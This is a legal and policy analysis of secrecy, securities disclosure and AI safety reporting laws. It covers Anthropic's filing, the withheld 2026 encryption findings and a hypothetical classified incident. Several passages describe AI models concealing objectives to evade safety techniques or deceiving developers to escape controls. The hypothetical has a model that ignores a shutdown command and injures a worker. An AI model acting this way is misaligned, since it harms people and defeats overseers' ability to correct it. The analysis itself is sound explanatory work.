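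An export restriction can cost much more than a lost government contract. Suppose an AI developer earns $60 billion a year, 30 percent of it from abroad, and half of that foreign revenue depends on restricted models. A complete ban would cost it $9 billion a year, or $750 million a month. The developer could publish these figures, but it might not be able to explain the cause if officials had imposed the restriction because of a classified assessment of what the model could do. Investors would then struggle to judge whether the next model would face the same restriction.

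The newsletter article *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) paraphrases the warnings about China in Anthropic's filing. Future American rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers with links to China or require new technical controls on access. China might respond by limiting the use of American models. Anthropic also warns that strict regulation in the West could help competitors in countries with looser rules. Many technology companies include similar warnings, but these are more pressing for a company whose exports the government has already restricted.

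Nolan also counts nationalization among the political risks. SpaceX's comparable warning is about other countries, such as Brazil, where its assets could be "subject to seizure or other expropriation". Anthropic's investors have reason to consider this risk from their own government as well.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and courts usually measure that compensation by market value. This would protect Anthropic's shareholders less well if officials had already classified its best research. Investors who did not know about a valuable secret might price the company far too low, and shareholders would find it hard to argue for more compensation without evidence they were not allowed to see.

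### What Anthropic says about its models

Anthropic's most unusual risk factors concern its own products. Nolan quotes the filing's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says that Claude models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If they behaved badly, they could introduce flaws into the company's systems or future models. Newer models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their behavior "may decline as a result". It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

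Readers disagreed about how candid the disclosures were. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal business. Both views are plausible. Defense contractors do not tell investors that their products might deceive them, which supports Nolan's view. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, which is much blunter than warning that it could happen.

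Classification would also threaten these passages more than any others. Anthropic can currently publish what it finds when it tests its own models. If the government paid for the tests and classified the results, an agency would have to approve any description of them before it appeared in a filing. The company could still warn in general terms that AI is dangerous, but investors would lose the details that make the current passages informative.

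The October filing was not final and left the price and number of shares blank. Mowshowitz expected the next amendment to add the price and third-quarter results. Liability under Section 11 depends on whether a registration statement is accurate when it takes effect, so Anthropic has to keep its statement up to date until then. Material developments after October 26 would belong in an amendment, and these might include the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found.

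### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's capital and governance structure as "novel". The company has five classes of shares, and the holders of three of them receive none of the profits.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
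| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It is meant to help Anthropic balance profit against its stated mission, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders hold a single Class F share that gives them a majority of the votes in elections for the remaining directors. An investor who bought every Class A share would have 49.9 percent of the votes and could not elect anyone without the founders' support.

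Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely despite the Trust's majority, because the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The Trust would take over once enough founders had left.

Anthropic's public shareholders have one advantage over those of SpaceX. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's mission and the interests of people it affects. Once such a company is listed, shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of it, or at least $2 million of its shares if that is less, can sue to enforce this duty. But the duty also gives directors a lawful reason to accept secret work that earns little or refuse secret work that would earn a lot, and courts would probably defer to either choice.

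#### Whether trustees could see classified work

Anthropic lists national security among the trustees' fields of expertise. But even a trustee who once worked for an intelligence agency would have to hold a current clearance and have a need to know to get access to a particular classified program.

If the responsible agency did not require the trustees to obtain clearances, Anthropic could exclude them from classified information with the same kind of resolution that contractors use for uncleared directors. But the resolution would have to affirm that the trustees are not in a position to harm classified contracts, which would be hard because they can replace most of the board.

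Trustees excluded from classified information could still ask for unclassified facts, such as how much revenue comes from secret contracts and which directors may see those contracts. They could not check whether an agency was using Claude for surveillance that Anthropic's policies forbid. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over this issue, and the trustees would have to choose directors to oversee it without knowing how well the current directors had done so.

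## The encryption weaknesses that AI laboratories kept secret in 2026

Researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption mathematics that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government, but they did not tell the public until December 5, 2026, after the government had issued a warning and the press had named them. Anthropic had apparently been withholding its discovery for some time when it sold shares to the public that November.

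No classification decision, secrecy order or contract that required the companies to stay silent has become public. They seem to have kept quiet after consulting officials, and the SEC's rules do not provide for that kind of secrecy.

### What the laboratories found

Most encryption depends on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but no published method lets it recover them from the product in a reasonable time. A better method would weaken every system that relies on the problem. Nobody can repair the mathematics, so users would have to switch to encryption based on a different problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US standards, published replacements in 2024. Cryptographers call them post-quantum standards because they should also withstand quantum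 computers.

In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the weaknesses they found have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The companies did not disclose the affected systems, the models involved, their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, supported this account. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

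An encryption weakness can be real but useless to attackers today. Suppose that breaking a key takes 2^128 steps with published methods and 2^100 with a new one. The new method is about 270 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to break the key. The weakness is still a danger because someone could improve the method further.

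### From private talks to a public warning

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration and the laboratories held private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing office that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The administration asked the laboratories to pause the work.

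Reuters reported that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" on this research since October and that Google had largely halted its own in November (Alspach, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*). The Information reported OpenAI's pause on November 30. On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

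On December 2 the NSA publicly told the operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. It said AI laboratories, which it did not name, had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the warning the same day. The Financial Times identified the two laboratories on December 3, and they confirmed its report on December 5.

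Anthropic held its initial public offering during the same months. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

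| 2026 | The encryption findings | Anthropic's share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Private talks with the government begin | SEC staff have had a confidential draft since June 1 |
| October | Anthropic's research reportedly enters a "holding pattern" | Public filing on October 26 |
| November | Google reportedly halts most of its research; the press reports OpenAI's pause | Amendment on November 2, pricing on November 18, first trading on November 19 |
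| December 2 | The NSA issues its warning | Shares have traded for almost two weeks |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement | |

#### The market reaction

Bitcoin fell more than 12 percent on December 3, to just over $52,000, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled*. Bitcoin owners authorize payments with digital signatures, which a good enough code-breaking method could forge. US stocks slipped that morning, as Choe (2026) reported in *Bitcoin drops toward $53,000, and U.S. stocks slip after a warning*, but finished mixed. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose 13.5 and 14 percent.

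Traders had little information about the threat. Tangermann (2026) noted in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* that technology leaders were vague about it and sometimes contradicted one another. Some investors may also have confused the secret findings with papers that Anthropic had published days earlier on lattice cryptography, a basis for several post-quantum standards. According to the joint statement, the findings and the papers are unrelated.

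### The NSA's account and the press's

On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked AI companies to pause this research, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The NSA's statement contradicts reporting by the New York Times and Reuters, which both relied on unnamed sources.

The laboratories' statement does not resolve the conflict. In it, the companies mention neither a request nor a pause, and they say in the present tense that both test their models' cryptographic abilities. But they also argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which they would have had little reason to write if nobody had suggested slowing down.

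Part of the dispute may be about wording. An agency that asked three companies to restrict one line of research could sincerely deny that it was slowing AI. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that the agency told the laboratories to stop. VandeHei instead describes a request from the administration, which may have come from another office, and says it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied.

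The dates are also imprecise. According to Faisal, the New York Times reported that the request came "in recent weeks", but Reuters dated Anthropic's holding pattern to October. Anthropic may have slowed down before anyone asked it to, or the request may be older than "recent weeks" suggests. A request was probably made, since so many news organizations reported one in some form, but its wording and who made it remain uncertain.

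### Whether any legal order applied

Ordinary classification does not fit the findings well. The 2009 order requires government ownership or control, and by all public accounts the findings came from the laboratories' own research, without either. The NSA could classify its own analysis of the findings and anything secret it told the companies in return. But giving the agency a copy of a private discovery does not obviously bring the company's own copy under government control.

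A secrecy order would have required a patent application, and neither laboratory has mentioned one. A contract requiring secrecy is harder to rule out, because both laboratories have had agreements since 2024 that let the Commerce Department's testing office examine models before release. The full texts are not public and may include confidentiality terms, though nobody has reported that such terms applied here.

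The 1951 statute on codes and communications intelligence poses a less obvious risk. It defines classified information as anything an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution on national security grounds, and does not mention an executive order. If the NSA had designated the findings this way, prosecutors might argue that publishing them was a crime, even though they would still fall outside Rules 171 and 0-6. Applying the statute to a private mathematical discovery would be novel, and no such designation is publicly known.

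The joint statement appears to describe voluntary restraint. The companies write that they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and describe the decision to withhold their methods as their own. Neither the statement nor VandeHei mentions a legal order. A secret order could still exist, but the public evidence suggests informal secrecy, meaning silence kept at a government's request without a legal order.

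#### How voluntary it was

A company may find it hard to refuse an informal request from a government with so much power over it. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government had already restricted exports of Anthropic's models. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

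The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. Neither laboratory has claimed that anyone coerced it. Both publicly supported the government's warning, and the White House circulated their joint statement.

The NSA has relied on voluntary restraint before. After the dispute over George Davida's encryption device in 1978, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Researchers could ignore the arrangement without penalty, and professors who complied had no shareholders to inform.

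### What an informal request means for an issuer

After an informal request, a company has no written agency statement to file under Rules 171 and 0-6. Disclosure rules still apply to it, and it cannot defend an omission by showing that it followed the SEC's procedure. Investors also get no sign that anything is missing. The disclosure delay for cyberattacks, which AT&T used, was also unavailable.

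Unlike a contractor with a classified program, the company can usually publish the fact without committing a crime, which makes its silence harder to excuse. A contractor's chief financial officer can say that the law forbade her to mention a canceled code-breaking contract, but an executive who agreed over the telephone to stay silent cannot use that defense.

The company might struggle to prove that the government had asked it to keep quiet. The state secrets privilege depends on the harm that disclosing evidence could cause, whether or not an agency has formally classified it. In a shareholder suit, the government could therefore try to keep evidence of the request out of court, and the company might be unable to explain its silence.

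Before filing, a careful company could send the NSA a draft sentence, such as "A US agency has asked us to limit some of our research", and insist on a written answer about whether it is classified. If the NSA declares it classified, the company files the agency's statement instead; otherwise, the company can publish the sentence. Both sides might prefer to avoid this exchange, because the agency may doubt that it has the power to classify the request, and the company may not want to test its relations with the government. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic asked for such an answer.

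A company can also postpone its share sale. The disclose-or-abstain rule from the Nacchio case applies to issuers as well. If the findings or the request were material and Anthropic could not disclose them, the cautious course was to wait. But delaying a record share sale would have been expensive and might have started rumors.

Google's position was easier. Its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but investors would not have grounds to sue under Rule 10b-5 just because a quarterly report didn't mention a halt to some research. OpenAI had filed only a confidential draft registration statement and will face the disclosure question if it goes public.

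### Anthropic's registration statement

Press coverage of Anthropic's filing does not appear to have identified any passage about the findings or the request. This is weak evidence that no such passage exists, because the journalists who summarized roughly 300 pages in October had no reason to look for one. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the November 2 amendment; the summary covers third-quarter results, larger computing commitments and a new warning about Anthropic's safety framework, but not cryptography.

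Anthropic was updating what it told investors about its models at the time, as its new warning shows. The company added that AI might "imminently" speed up its research enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy. It could have added a sentence about cryptography in the same amendment or a later one. The final prospectus, dated November 18 according to the buyers' guide *Anthropic IPO*, matters most for a suit by buyers.

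If the final prospectus does not mention the encryption weaknesses, a court would have to decide what Anthropic knew by November 18 and whether the rules on risk factors and known uncertainties required the company to mention them. Withholding the exact discovery dates may deny foreign rivals useful clues, but shareholders would need those dates to show what the company knew.

General warnings could also lead investors to claim that they were misled. Anthropic's October filing warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). If officials had already asked the company to stop some of its research, investors might argue that it was misleading to describe government action as only a possibility. Anthropic could answer that the passage concerns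 political hostility to its safety views, and that it disclosed its dispute with the Pentagon elsewhere in the filing.

### Whether the secret was material

The test of probability and magnitude in *Basic* could give different answers for the discovery itself and for the government's response to it.

The cost of replacing Anthropic's own encryption was probably minor. The company now plans to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than it had planned. If the faster schedule cost $300 million, that would be less than 2 percent of its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, and Anthropic would have had to spend much of the money eventually. Every other company that uses the affected systems has the same problem.

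Harm to customers was less likely but could be far more serious. Businesses send Claude confidential documents over encrypted connections, and attackers who found the same weaknesses first might be able to read them. A breach that cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent would be a loss of $75 billion at the offering price. If it had a 1 percent chance of happening before the new encryption was in place, the expected loss would be $750 million, or 0.05 percent of the company's value.

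Limits on research are the strongest reason to think investors would have cared. A pause in code-breaking work alone would cost little, because Anthropic does not sell code-breaking. But officials worried by this ability might hold back a model that Anthropic wants to sell. A 20 percent chance of a one-quarter delay costing $3 billion in revenue would mean an expected loss of $600 million, or about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. VandeHei says the administration rejected or pulled back some models. If one of them was Anthropic's, that would have mattered more to investors than the encryption findings.

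Anthropic could reply that the findings posed no immediate threat and were in some ways good news. A model that helps find new weaknesses in heavily studied mathematics is likely to be valuable for other work too, so an investor who had been told everything in November might have paid more for the shares.

Under *Basic*, the danger of disclosing the findings early is relevant to the duty to disclose, not to materiality. A badly timed disclosure could still have made an attack more likely and so increased the harm to shareholders.

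The price movements of December 3 do not settle the question either. They show that investors cared about threats to encryption, but the biggest reported movements were in bitcoin and the shares of security companies. Movements in Anthropic's own shares would be more relevant, but even those would reflect the combined effect of the discovery, the reported pause and the general alarm.

Buyers would also need to have suffered a loss. Damages under Section 11 start from the price the buyer paid, capped at the offering price, so someone who paid $83 and can sell for more has nothing to recover under it. No court has considered any of these questions.

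### Time to repair or time to trade

The best reason for delay is that replacing encryption takes years. Before the discoveries, NIST planned to phase out the older public-key methods by 2035. Hostile governments would have learned from an early announcement, even one without technical details, that a better attack existed and was worth looking for. Waiting also gave the NSA time to prepare instructions, which it published with the warning. Although VandeHei is critical of how much the government hides, he called its handling of the findings "smart, proactive thinking".

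An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so each month the weaknesses stayed secret left more messages exposed to a future attack. Users who did not know about the weaknesses had no reason to hurry to change their encryption. The public also had to rely on the companies and officials involved to decide when to disclose them. Unlike a secrecy order, an informal request for secrecy does not have to be renewed each year, and it may leave no record for other officials to review.

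Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts the case for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers also come to trust a system by testing it hard. She does not think the findings show that current encryption is failing, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026). Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers. Her argument supports withholding a method while users switch to new encryption, but gives little support to an indefinite pause.

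#### Who could have traded on it

By December 2 staff at the laboratories, American officials and the British agency all knew more than investors did. Some executives elsewhere may also have known something. The day before the warning, Matthew Prince, who runs the listed internet company Cloudflare, told Fortune that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure (Nolan, 2026, *'This isn't over'*). He could have reached that view from public research, and there is no public evidence that he or anyone else traded on the secret.

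Someone who expected the warning could have sold bitcoin or bought shares in CrowdStrike, as well as trading Anthropic's shares. In 2024 a California jury found a drug company employee liable for insider trading because he had bought options in a similar company after learning that his employer was about to be sold. The commodities regulator has its own fraud rule that can cover bitcoin trades, and a 2012 law bars federal officials from profiting from confidential information they learn at work.

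These rules are harder to enforce when the secrecy is informal. Investigators can compare a special access program's list of members with trading records, but a request passed along in meetings may leave no such list. Under Anthropic's October filing, existing shareholders would also sell some of their shares in the offering. Anthropic named them in the prospectus, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them knew about the findings.

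#### The rules the NSA is considering

The NSA may replace informal requests with formal restrictions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the agency is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Laboratories might also have to show the agency significant findings first. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NSA has already shared these proposals with AI companies.

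According to Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026), industry leaders and independent experts say such controls would harm national security. The headline of Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The NSA would also need a legal basis for them. It can attach conditions to a contract or to access to its own secrets, but it has no general power to license private mathematical research.

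Formal rules could still give investors more warning than they had in November. If an agency validly classified a finding that a company was required to disclose, shareholders would at least learn from the agency's written statement that the company had left something out.

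## AI safety reporting laws and their national security exceptions

Securities law protects people who buy shares, while newer laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report dangers from their models to officials and the public. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three allow secrecy for national security on looser terms than the SEC's rules do, and none clearly addresses models that run on classified networks.

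### What the three laws require

The laws share most of their wording. They cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows the common pattern. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

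A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it supplies a new or substantially modified model to anyone outside the company. About every three months, it sends state officials a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
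- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A spy who stole a model's weights would not trigger a report unless somebody was hurt as a result.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident occurred |
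| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exception for federal contracts | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

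In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's requirement to publish a framework also starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's amending bill contains no audit requirement, although JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the state's law as requiring audits too. The bill replaced the law's original text, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

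The fines are small for the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue in about eight minutes.

The public will learn little about individual incidents. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and officials will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois summary must leave out anything that would compromise national security. California and New York have the same rule.

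All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can sue to enforce this ban, but investors could still cite such a statement as a half-truth in a securities suit.

### Redacting for national security

The three laws use nearly identical terms for redactions. A developer may remove material from the documents it publishes if another law requires this, or if removal is "necessary to protect" public safety, "the national security of the United States" or the company's own cybersecurity and trade secrets. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the full text for five years.

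A developer must normally announce a redaction and give the reason. For example, it might write that it has removed two pages about a test of the model's biological knowledge because publishing them could help an enemy. But it must explain the redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If the test's existence is secret, the developer can leave out the pages without telling readers.

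The state laws let the developer decide which redactions national security requires, without the written agency statement required by the SEC's Rules 171 and 0-6. The redacted information does not have to be classified. A developer could rely on an informal request from the NSA if it could show that the redaction was necessary. The attorney general could dispute the need for a redaction, but might never learn of one the developer had not announced.

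California's law probably did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to report the encryption weaknesses they found in 2026. No one is known to have been hurt, and the companies used unreleased models to find the weaknesses. At most, they had to include the findings in their confidential summaries about internal use.

#### Who may read the full text

California's law does not expressly give any official the right to read the unredacted documents, although the state's attorney general could demand them in a lawsuit. New York's law does not provide for access either, but its new office can make rules that require more reporting.

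Illinois gives the most access to a private auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid notes. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer then publishes the auditor's report with redactions and sends the state a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still withhold the redacted parts, so the auditor may see more than the state does.

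Even the auditor has no right to classified material, and checking compliance with an Illinois statute does not obviously count as a need to know.

The redaction clauses apply to documents that developers publish, but they do not mention the confidential incident reports that developers send to state officials. A developer that wanted to leave secrets out of an incident report would have to rely on federal law or, in California, on its contract.

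### Federal work and federal law

Each state's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the military used a model to plan a lawful attack, the resulting deaths would fall outside the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists this exclusion among the features of New York's final law.

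The exclusion affects only two of the four kinds of reportable incident, because the other two do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A loss of control that injures someone, for example, is a critical safety incident even if it happens during lawful federal work.

California's law has a much broader exception. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. An agency could therefore block a report by putting a confidentiality clause in the contract, without classifying anything. "Strictly" presumably means the developer cannot obey both the contract and the law. The exception would not cover a developer that supplies its model through another contractor, because that developer has no contract with the government.

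The New York and Illinois laws have no national security exception, but the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a state cannot require a company to commit a federal crime by revealing classified information.

An older federal law may protect intelligence work more than the exceptions in AI safety reporting laws do. In 2006 officials in five states tried to find out whether telephone companies had given the NSA customers' calling records, and the federal government sued to stop them. In 2008 Congress barred states from investigating an "electronic communication service provider" for allegedly helping an intelligence agency and from requiring disclosure of that help. Vaughn Walker, the judge in the AT&T surveillance case, upheld the ban in 2009.

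The definition of a provider includes companies that offer computer processing to the public over a network, which could include an AI developer that sells online access to its models. If so, none of the three states could make that developer report on its work for the NSA, even if the work was unclassified. No court appears to have applied the ban to an AI company.

#### Attempts to override the state laws

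President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but as JD Supra notes, the order itself did not override any. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the other main attempts to counter these laws up to November 29 as a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, neither of which is a statute.

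Congress could override the laws more directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, still pending in late November, would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

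States could still receive incident reports under a federal reporting system. All three laws let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would still require developers to give the state a copy of each report sent to federal authorities.

### The European exclusion

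The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that organizations supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on whether the work is secret, and it applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes, so if an army lends such a system to the police or uses it for disaster relief, the act applies to that use. The exclusion also refers to systems, and the act has separate rules for the general-purpose models they run on. A developer that sells its most capable model in Europe must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", even if it also supplies a modified version to a defense ministry. The act is unclear on whether the developer must report a failure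 of the military version when the cause might also affect the public one.

### A failure on a classified network

Suppose a large developer sells a public model in all three states and in Europe. It also supplies a modified version under a Defense Department contract. That version manages the power supply at a military base in the United States over a classified network. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the modified model ignores a shutdown command and injures an electrician. One of the developer's cleared engineers sees it happen and cuts the power, which ends the danger.

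The failure is a loss of control that caused an injury, so it is a critical safety incident in all three states. The 24-hour deadline does not apply because the danger has passed.

| Law | Who must be told | Deadline | What secrecy stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | March 16 | Anything the contract or federal law forbids the developer to reveal |
| New York | The new office, if the model was at least partly developed, supplied or operating in the state | 9 a.m. on March 4 | Anything federal law forbids the developer to reveal |
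| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on March 4 | Anything federal law forbids the developer to reveal |
| EU AI Act | Probably nobody, unless the public model has the same flaw | None | The defense exclusion applies whether or not the system is secret |

A minimal report would give the date, the reason the event counts as an incident and a short description. The developer might write that a modified version of its model escaped control on March 1 and that one person was hurt. That sentence could well be unclassified, but under the standard Defense Department contract clause the developer still needs written approval to release it and must request that approval at least ten business days ahead. If it asks on March 1, the earliest planned release date is March 15, which is one day before California's deadline but 11 days after those in New York and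 Illinois.

The contracting officer could answer sooner but does not have to. In California, the contract exception would excuse the developer if approval never came. In the other two states, the developer would have to argue that federal contracting rules override the state deadline. The SEC's rules let the attorney general postpone disclosure of a cyberattack, but none of the three state laws gives a federal official a formal power to postpone an incident report.

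If the existence of the modified version is classified, the developer could not file even the minimal report in the ordinary way. Some state officials hold federal clearances under a program President Obama created in 2010. The homeland security staff who receive reports in Illinois are more likely to have clearances than the financial regulators in New York. Officials with clearances would also need the federal agency to agree that they had a need to know.

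Another difficulty is deciding when the company learned of the failure. The engineer knew at once but may not be allowed to tell the uncleared staff who file state reports. A company is normally treated as knowing what its employees learn on the job, so the deadline probably runs from 9 a.m. on March 1. A developer doing classified work therefore needs at least one cleared person who can decide what to report and when.

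The military customer would know about the failure, but the state laws don't require it to tell anyone. The Pentagon's security rules require cleared contractors to report cyber incidents on their own classified systems, but this network belongs to the customer, and the rules mainly cover intrusions.

The public most needs to know whether the ordinary model would also ignore a shutdown command. If the developer's staff can reproduce the fault in that model, the company can fix it and describe it without mentioning the base. But the cleared engineer may not be allowed to tell them what to look for, in which case even the repair could depend on the agency's permission.

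### Where an employee can report a danger

If the engineer believes the developer and its customer are ignoring the problem, she can still give classified details only to cleared people with a need to know, which rules out journalists and most state officials.

The safest recipient is usually an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside a federal agency. The Defense Department and the main intelligence agencies each have one, and their cleared staff can receive secret documents through secure channels.

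A 1998 law lets employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors tell Congress about an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem in running a classified intelligence activity. They first report it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass the complaint on accurately, the employee can go to the committees directly, after giving notice and following instructions on protecting classified information.

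A model that ignores shutdown commands on an intelligence network could qualify as an urgent concern, but an objection to any use of AI for surveillance might not, because the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An agency head can also delay a complaint. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence did not forward a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president within the required seven days, after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern.

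The SEC is a suitable place for the engineer's complaint if the company has misled investors. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report securities fraud. The engineer should keep secrets out of the complaint, since SEC staff may not be cleared for the program. She could still say that the company's August report was wrong about its revenue from government customers, and cite unclassified evidence.

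#### State protection

SB 53 and SB 315 protect employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general or "a federal authority". State law can therefore protect someone who takes a classified problem to a federal inspector general. But the laws protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who installs models on military networks might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

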